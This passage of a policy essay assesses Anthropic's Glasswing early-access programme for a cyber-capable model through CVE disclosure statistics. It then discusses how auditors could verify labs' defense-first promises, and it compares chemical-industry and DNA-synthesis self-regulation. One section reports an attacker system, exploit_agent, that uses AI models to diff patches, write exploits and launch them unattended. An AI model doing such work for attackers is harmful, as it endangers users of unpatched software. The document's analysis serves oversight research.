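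The study follows 13 firms with access: Anthropic, its eleven outside launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to router makers such as Tenda. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of these firms could join Glasswing. The terms also bar Russian companies, but few publish CVE records. Mosk adds nine of them in one test, but they had ten vulnerabilities in total, so they hardly affect the result.

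The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that got something new with the change in a group that didn't, assuming that both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Glasswing firm went from 30 disclosures a month to 90 while a Chinese firm went from 4 to 6. The Chinese firm grew by half, so the Glasswing firm should have reached 45 without access. The other 45 count as the effect of access, which doubled the firm's disclosures. Lasting differences between the firms, such as size, drop out of the calculation. But if something else changed for only one group around the time of the launch, the estimate would wrongly include its effect.

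Mosk used every CVE record published from January 2024 to October 2026, about 176,000, and added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. The main analysis compares the six months before the launch with the six months after it, spanning October 2025 to September 2026.

A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. It stops at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined in the June expansion, whose members Anthropic didn't name.

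### More flaws, fixed as quickly as before

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more per firm per month from a starting average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the typical flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The increase extended beyond memory errors, which AI can confirm easily because the program crashes. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much.

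Organizations varied widely around the average. Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to nearly 600 between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike barely changed. Mosk's estimated increase is about 210% when large firms are given more weight.

These vulnerabilities were mostly new discoveries. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and it would have been long if firms had been clearing out old reports.

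The clearest sign that the model mattered is the rise in flaws credited to the firms' own security teams in CVE records and company advisories, from about 4 per firm per month before access to 32 afterwards. But reports from outsiders rose by more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54, and most of these outsiders presumably didn't have Mythos Preview. Some of the 120% may therefore reflect people with public AI models who preferred to search Chrome or Windows rather than a Chinese router.

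To check whether firms could keep up with the fixes, Mosk used dates recorded by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the program, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Debian, Red Hat and other Linux distributors also kept their pace, taking a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

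This is reassuring about the flaws that firms fixed, but the program publishes a record only once the vendor has a fix, so the backlog of unfixed flaws could have grown enormously without affecting these figures. That backlog could be large, because Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic counted more than ten thousand serious flaws found in Glasswing's first weeks, though by a larger group of organizations.

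### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, which became a much smaller share of the vulnerabilities the firms published. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not measurably change, so the lower share is not clear evidence of protection.

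A share can fall this way simply because the total grows. The 13 firms published about 340 vulnerabilities a month before the launch and about 675 a month in April and May. In both periods, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's flaws within three months, so the exploited share fell from 1.9% to 1.0%. The zero-day share is especially prone to this effect. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone is using it, whereas a flaw a model finds by reading code is usually one nobody has used. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

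Early access protects people if defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, which should reduce the number of zero-days used in attacks. Mosk acknowledges that this number hasn't fallen but gives a fair reason to wait. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and the Glasswing firms see only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect so soon. Mosk's summary, that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them, is true as worded, but most of these fixes probably prevented no attacks, because attackers never exploit the great majority of flaws.

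The study better supports the more modest conclusion that publishing so many flaws did not set off an obvious wave of attacks. The new flaws were about as likely to attract attackers as earlier ones, according to a standard forecasting score. At the old exploitation rate, 675 disclosures a month would have led to about 13 exploited flaws instead of the actual 6.5. Perhaps attackers can exploit only a limited number of flaws at once.

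Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks holds for all exploitation within three months, where the 95% range runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. It doesn't hold for attacks that began only after publication, where the published standard errors allow anything from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a threefold rise. AI should help most with these attacks, because attackers can start from the patch. The counts also cover only flaws published by the end of May.

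### Where outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms who had found at least one published flaw in 2024. Many are freelancers who earn bug bounties. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than those who had never worked on it, after allowing for their earlier output. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

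The percentages are large because most researchers find very few flaws. For those who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop is about one flaw per researcher every two years.

Mosk attributes the decline to the firms' own teams now finding the flaws first, which leads outsiders to look elsewhere. If so, Glasswing indirectly helped companies that never had access, a benefit that wouldn't appear in any access log. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Mosk notes that part of the decline may continue a drift that began in 2025. New competition also came from people with no credits in 2024, since the number of flaws in Glasswing code found only by such people quadrupled. The study doesn't measure earnings, so it can't show whether bug hunters are worse off.

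### Which doubts the tests answer

Anthropic picked partners with huge amounts of important code, and these firms might have been about to search it harder even without early access. Mosk ran several tests for this and other problems. The percentages below are approximate conversions of the study's estimates.

| Possible problem | Test | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms were already pulling ahead | Allow for their earlier trend; pretend the launch happened in April 2025 | Increase of 99%; no effect from the pretend launch | Little |
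| A single firm drives the result | Leave out each firm in turn | Increases between 100% and 139% | Little |
| China began suppressing disclosures | Track who publishes flaws in Chinese products | Chinese vendors published more themselves, 62 a month against 46 | Flaws that reached no public database |
| Small Chinese vendors are a poor comparison | Keep only 27 named technology firms | Increase of about 90% | They are still smaller and under different rules |
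| Chinese firms in general are a poor comparison | Use 26 large non-Chinese firms, to the end of May | Increase of about 40%, of borderline significance | Two months is short, and some of the 26 may have had access |
| Anthropic's other models did the work | Separate out any jump from February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out | Increase of about 63% left for Mythos Preview | Other companies' models |

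The tests account well for trends and the influence of single firms, but they are less able to show exactly what caused the increase. The short window explains much of the difference between the 40% figure and the headline result, since the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months and grew later. In the test for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview may have caused some of the jump since February, because partners were already using it in March.

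Chinese firms also could not use GPT-5.5 or other leading American models, so the 120% is better understood as the effect of access to American AI, including Mythos, rather than Mythos alone. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos, but one of those 26 firms is Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos by May and had used it to find 2,000 bugs. If others among the 26 also had access, the 40% estimate is too low.

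Cloudflare also shows that a company may disclose far fewer vulnerabilities than it finds. In Mosk's data, it published none in April or May. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking customers to do anything, and often doesn't request a CVE number, so the absence isn't necessarily suspicious. But a study of CVE records can miss nearly all the benefit of early access at such a company.

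None of the study's tests cover patch installation, since the public records show when a vendor had a fix but not when a hospital or bank installed it. Mosk acknowledges that the results are therefore about how vendors disclose and repair flaws, not about the security of software in use.

### Was it the model or the money?

Glasswing gave its partners free credits as well as a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate the effects of the two in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

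Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding software flaws. Scores on every benchmark were already too close to the maximum, and discoveries surged at the same time as spending. Older models were already good at this, and Mythos Preview's practical advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

Mosk's estimate therefore covers the combined effect of the model, the credits and presumably a good deal of attention from senior managers. Anyone writing a defense-first release commitment should care how much each contributed. If most of the benefit came from the credits, a lab could deliver much of it by paying for scans with a model that is already public. Early access matters more if the benefit came mostly from the model.

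Epoch AI's counts confirm that the surge was large. Its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that 21 major software and hardware organizations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVE records in June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before the Mythos announcement. A later update by Epoch AI (2026) gives about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. June is now only a little over three times the earlier record, because revised severity ratings raised that record from about 440 to 490. Because such revisions change the results, anyone who uses this data to check a promise should keep a dated copy.

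These counts have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the rise Glasswing caused. The surge has also spread. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers everyone who issues CVE records, shows the monthly total rising from 5,923 in March to 17,223 in November. This spread will make it much harder to find firms that AI hasn't affected for comparison when the next model arrives.

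### What attackers gained

Early figures for 2026 were mostly good for defenders. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of the year, or 1.4% of the CVEs published. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, though growth in the number of CVEs published could also explain this fall. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Glasswing. But the median time from publication to known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

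*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's count is narrower than VulnCheck's. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, though exploited vulnerabilities were only 0.23% of the year's disclosures. Zero-days averaged 11 a month, up from 8 in 2025, and reached 22 in August.

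Google attributes most of the growth to attacks that start after a flaw becomes public, and considers it possible that attackers are using AI to study patches. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November the company's analysts found direct evidence of this on an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several commercial and locally run models. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation with no person involved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

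Attackers don't need a restricted model for sophisticated work either. In October the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome bugs into an attack that could run code on Windows. It took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Google has fixed the bugs, but a criminal group could presumably try the same thing.

None of this proves that Glasswing failed. Attacks might have risen faster without it, and Google's totals cover all vendors, most of which had no early access. But the rise weakens any claim that early access made the internet as a whole safer in 2026. It is also a reason to focus less on finding flaws and more on installing patches.

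### Data for the next release

Outsiders could repeat Mosk's study for another model, and the existing one can improve with time, because its fixed one-, two- and three-month windows work for later flaws too. But the next study would depend on information that only labs and firms have. The most useful would be:

- the date each organization first used the model, and either its name or a code that an auditor can match to its CVE records
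- how much each organization used the model each month, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending
- monthly totals of flaws that each organization confirmed and fixed, including those with no CVE record
- the date of discovery and the model used, in the CVE record itself
- anonymous data from software makers on how many users had installed each patch after 7, 30 and 90 days

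CVE records have no standard tag for crediting AI, though adding one would take very little effort. Researchers instead have to search through hand-typed credits. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits* lists 27 different entries that match "OpenAI". Some name employees, some name a partner company, and one names the model and its reasoning setting.

The CVE Program could use its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* to fix this. The pilot would let leading AI companies issue CVE numbers for flaws they find in other people's software. They would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each flaw, and publish a record for every qualifying flaw they disclose, however minor. This would make the flaws easier to count, but the requirements don't include the discovery date or the model used. The companies also couldn't issue numbers for products whose makers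 already issue their own, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple. Those makers would have to add the date and model themselves.

Even with better data, early and late recipients would be hard to compare because the lab chooses who goes first. When more organizations qualify than the lab can admit at once, it could draw lots for the order. If Anthropic had admitted a random half of its 150 or so June newcomers immediately and the rest six weeks later, outsiders could have compared two similar groups under the same disclosure rules, without using Chinese firms as a comparison. The drawback is that about 75 organizations would have waited six weeks for a tool that might have protected them. A lab could reasonably exempt power grids and other organizations for which a delay would be most dangerous, and draw lots only among the rest.

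## What could an auditor confirm that the public cannot?

An auditor with access to a lab's records could settle most arguments about whether the lab kept a defense-first promise, because those arguments are mostly about dates and amounts that the lab has already written down. Outside evaluators now work with non-public information from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they mainly study how dangerous the models are. Neither company appears to have asked them specifically to check what defenders received.

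### The facts that only insiders hold

| Fact | What the public knows about Glasswing | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| When the lab first measured the capability | Partners were already using Mythos Preview in March | Test logs, training records |
| Who had access on which day | The names of the launch partners and a few others, without dates | Access logs, contracts |
| Credits actually used | A ceiling of $100 million | Billing and usage records |
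| Flaws held back | Totals for open-source software, little about partners' own code | The internal list of findings, with the reason each one is waiting |
| Why the lab chose the release date | Anthropic's statement that its safeguards were robust enough | Release checklists, meeting notes, messages, interviews |

The date of the first test matters because the lab decides when to run it. Suppose a lab promises to give defenders a model within 30 days of a passing score. If it finished training in January and ran the test in April, it could use the model privately for three months and still keep the promise. An auditor could detect the delay by comparing the test logs with the training records.

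A lab that holds back reports of flaws should explain why, as well as disclose how many it is holding. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report thousands of flaws that outside firms have confirmed. An auditor could check whether it reports the most serious ones first, and whether it is holding any back for another reason, such as a request from a customer or a government.

The reason for a release date is the hardest of these to establish. An auditor could find out when Anthropic picked June 9 for Fable 5, and so whether it had already scheduled the release when it said on June 2 that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards. But an auditor can only confirm reasons that people recorded or will give in an interview. If executives were worried about a rival's launch and never wrote it down, the auditor might miss it.

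Private records can reveal uncertainty that a lab's public statements leave out, as a recent case from another part of AI safety shows. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

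METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, had access to the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but it was firmer than the evidence, and outsiders couldn't have known that. A lab could also state the length of a head start or a total of credits more firmly than its evidence supports.

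### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. They published the scheme in January, so the last column of this table shows what they expected then.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
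| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to several systems; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Mostly based on evidence the auditor gathered; can catch negligence and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very likely to be right; can catch most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
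| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Holds up even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor more or less accepts the company's statements, while an AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but draws conclusions from direct evidence. The AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the sampled records are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving the audit team.

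The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were out of reach for technical and organizational reasons. At AAL-3, an auditor should be able to rule out a large undisclosed training run. The company would need to account for its computing power with records that are hard to fake, and the tools for this are immature. AAL-4 adds chips that can prove what they ran, monitoring software with a mathematical proof that it works as intended, and the destruction of some chips to look for tampering. It also needs several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and probably a government's involvement. The 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

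Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of these researchers work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some stake in the field's growth. The scheme is still useful, mainly because it requires auditors to state how much they took on trust.

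Defense-first promises may be easier to audit than the claims Brundage and colleagues had in mind. A secret training run might leave traces only inside the company. But when a lab gives a model to 150 defenders, each defender has its own contracts, invoices and emails, which the lab can't edit. A lab could therefore find it quite hard to fool AAL-2 auditors about a head start, even though the same auditors might miss a hidden model.

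### A worked audit of a 75-day head start

Under the rewritten version of Anthropic's June promise, the 75 days start when the 150th organization first uses the model, and at least 50 of the organizations must be utilities, hospitals or volunteer-run software projects. A lab could announce that the 150th organization first used the model on March 1, then release the model on May 20, 80 days later.

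An AAL-1 auditor might spend a month checking whether a lab put defense first. The lab hands over a list showing which organizations got the defenders' version of the model and when, a signed statement that the list is complete, and the document approving the release. It also lets the auditor test both the defenders' version and the public one. The auditor checks that the list is consistent and that the defenders' version does work the public version refuses.

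An AAL-2 auditor would take several months and ask for the records behind the list. There is some precedent for this. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The table shows what each audit could conclude if it found no problems.

| Claim | AAL-1: record and conclusion | AAL-2: record and conclusion |
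|---|---|---|
| The lab measured the capability when it said it did | Test report: the stated score and date are consistent with the lab's other documents | Raw test logs, training dates and a partial rerun: the score is reproducible, and the lab didn't put off the test |
| 150 organizations had used the model by March 1 | The lab's list: it contains 150 names with dates no later than March 1 | Access logs and defenders' own records: the sampled organizations had really begun work by then |
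| At least 50 were utilities, hospitals or volunteer projects | The lab's labels: it has classed at least 50 this way | Contracts and public registers: the labels are fair |
| Defenders got the promised capability | Tests of the version supplied: it does advanced security work | Tests plus samples of live traffic: defenders used the same version that the auditor tested |
| Each defender had enough free use to scan its main code once | Summary of credits: the lab granted the stated amount | Billing records, token counts and interviews with defenders: the credits were usable and large enough |
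| No ordinary customer had the model before May 20 | Signed statement: the lab says so | Account permissions and interviews with sales staff: no sign of other customers in the systems examined |
| The lab followed its own release rules | Approval document: the required people signed it | Decision records and interviews: they signed after the safeguard tests ended, and no one overruled an objection |

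The two audits could reach opposite verdicts even if nobody lied. For example, 20 of the organizations might have had accounts by March 1 but not sent their first request until April 10, after their lawyers had approved the terms. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the account creation dates on the lab's list and confirm a head start of 80 days. An AAL-2 auditor would see from the access logs that the 150th organization started on April 10, which cuts the head start to 40 days and breaks the promise.

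The auditor could write to all 150 organizations, but a smaller random sample would do nearly as well. If 15 of the dates were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. The auditor should choose the sample and contact the defenders directly, because the lab might pick its happiest customers.

An AAL-2 audit could still suffer from what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines the most visible system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. In an audit of a head start for defenders, the equivalent would be missing a private preview for a large customer, run on separate servers under another name. The auditor might check every account in the defender program and never learn of the preview.

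Some conclusions also go out of date sooner than others. If 150 organizations had the model by March 1, that will still be true next year. But a finding that the public version's safeguards work may be out of date within days if the lab changes a filter, so the auditor should state the date and software version it applies to.

Neither audit can establish whether 75 days was long enough, but an auditor could give researchers the access dates they need to study that.

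### Who is inside the labs now

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do.

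The publication terms are fairly generous to METR. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had much weaker terms for one of its other reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, though it made no redactions.

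METR's largest published assessment is an example of this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. The team was the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. The assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and depth, although METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than auditing a promise.

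The public could check very little of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that report, not just the categories in the October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, so earlier terms may have applied.

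A UK House of Commons committee then tried to get the missing evidence. In a December 4 letter on Anthropic's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the information could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

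An audit of a defense-first promise would require less of this secrecy. A rival would gain little from learning that a hospital group first used Mythos 5 on June 20. But the defenders are Anthropic's customers, so their names and usage could fall under "customer data". METR could avoid most of the problem by publishing dates and totals without names.

It is unclear whether METR's job includes such an audit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Those commitments could easily include promises to defenders, but the reviews listed in METR's *Updates* cover other topics, such as sabotage, automated research and the monitoring of AI agents.

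In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a finding much less useful, for example if an auditor found in May that defenders never got their promised head start but didn't publish until August.

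The six security firms that review Claude's findings provide useful evidence about the quality of its reports, but they don't check who had access to the model or when.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, could bring in more auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models for cybersecurity and other risks, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

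In early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day. Anthropic might argue that METR already counts as its auditor, since the accord allows an "evaluator".

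| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can redact or delay | Are defender promises in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Redactions in set categories; no veto | Arguably, as "commitments"; no published review of them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | METR takes no company money; unclear for the others | Redactions of confidential information; requests for delay | Unclear, since each scope is agreed separately |
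| Six security firms | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic decides what to publish | Only the accuracy of reported flaws |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably each company | No reported terms | Safeguards against cyber misuse, but apparently not early access or funding |

### Objections, and how far the replies go

An auditor who depends on a lab for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit. They also suggest a body to inspect auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

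METR is funded by donations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens. Gyges argues that this isn't enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at the labs and work in a shared building that hosts lab employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges suggests that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

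METR discloses these ties, and its published findings don't read like those of a captured auditor. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The point about authority is harder to answer, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but couldn't make Anthropic restore its access. A lab could help by promising access for a fixed period and agreeing in advance that the auditor could announce any early termination.

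Critics also worry that audits will cover too little. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The objection is strong for a claim such as "our model is safe", but much weaker for a promised head start of a stated number of days, because the lab could fix the problem by writing a promise that auditors can verify.

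But a precise promise can make an audit misleadingly narrow. If the auditor has no mandate to look at unreported flaws, a lab might pass an audit of its 75-day promise while thousands of confirmed flaws remain unreported. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the company as a whole, which is the right aim but costs a lot more. A cheaper improvement would be for the auditor to list what the audit excluded next to the conclusion, on the first page of the report.

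There may not be enough qualified people either. METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced", according to a statement in *The situation we are in*. METR spent about 27 person-weeks assessing one question at Anthropic. The same effort at all six companies in the accord would take one person more than three years. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments, so money is probably not its main constraint now, but hiring and training evaluators takes time. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so counting each company's evaluators separately overstates the supply.

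Much of a defense-first audit is ordinary work, such as matching invoices to server logs, and doesn't require knowing how to test a model for deception. A general audit firm could check access and credits, and subcontract a few security specialists to test the model and assess the flaws held back. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of subcontracting. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

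The danger of leaks is more specific to cybersecurity, because an auditor who copies a lab's list of unpatched flaws gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

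Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the lab's premises and devices, and by splitting the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. They can avoid most of it, because they don't need details of flaws to check access dates or credits. To check the flaws held back, they could open a random sample of sealed entries in the lab's office and take away only the results. Some risk would remain, since an auditor's notes on who has a powerful model would interest a spy. I doubt that justifies refusing an audit, since many partner companies already hold details of their own unpatched flaws.

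### The chemical industry's experience

Audits of AI labs are too new for anyone to know whether they change the labs' behavior. The chemical industry has tried something similar for much longer. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, the main US chemical trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a program of codes on safety and pollution. In the early years, members assessed themselves and faced little penalty for falling short.

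King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of a chemical industry self-regulation program with those of other chemical companies, and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. A lab that signs a letter on cyber defense has much the same opportunity.

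Later research is mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program. But in a companion paper, they found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the plant's neighbors.

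If that is right, labs will most reliably keep promises that also serve their own interests. Free credits bring in customers, so labs have a commercial reason to give them out. A longer head start for defenders delays sales to everyone else, so an auditor should check that promise most closely.

The trade association later required outside certification of members' management systems. The two emissions studies use data from before that requirement, so they can't show how much it helped. A company can follow certified procedures and still pollute more than its neighbor. Likewise, a lab could earn a certificate for a well-run defender program that gave hospitals the model one day before everyone else. To rule that out, an auditor would have to certify when each group got the model.

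## What do biosecurity pledges show about checking from outside?

Anyone can test a company by placing an order, without the permission an auditor needs to see its records. Researchers have done this with companies that make DNA, many of which promised years ago to check what they sell and to whom. In the best-known test, 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments of a dangerous virus to a customer who should have made them suspicious. Outsiders could learn a good deal from a similar test about how AI labs treat defenders who apply for access, but very little about head starts.

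### The gene makers' pledge

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online, and some viruses have genomes short enough to build from it. A DNA company could therefore supply part of a weapon without knowing it.

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London apartment, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium. The industry's pledge came after that order. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The trade magazine GEN reported that they made 80% of all synthesized genes at the time.

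ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* announces the founders' common five-part protocol. Members compare the full sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer is, keep records, refuse or report suspicious orders, and follow the law. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine institutions doing legitimate research.

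This pledge is more specific than most of what AI labs promised defenders in 2026, since it covers every order. Its weakness was that a company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but as of 2022 the consortium did not require any further test.

Most DNA companies are also outside the consortium, which had 23 members in 2022. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the US. This strategy was written by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 700 providers, presumably because it includes makers of shorter pieces. Only a small fraction of them have screening that the public can identify, and many of the rest work in countries whose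 governments have never addressed screening.

Companies that screen have costs that their competitors avoid. They can compare sequences cheaply with free software, but checking a customer by hand costs about $14, according to a study that IFP cites. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so checking a new customer could take 7–20% of the first sale. With AI help, the check costs $1.18, or less than 2%. That would remove much of the expense but not the delay, and customers who dislike waiting can buy from another company.

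In IFP's model of an attacker choosing among suppliers, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% hardly matters, because a determined buyer can find one that doesn't. The benefit grows quickly only above 50–60%. These figures depend on assumed probabilities, but it seems right that patchy screening does little, and the same applies to AI labs. One lab's careful release protects defenders much less if a rival sells a similar model without restrictions.

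### What 38 companies did

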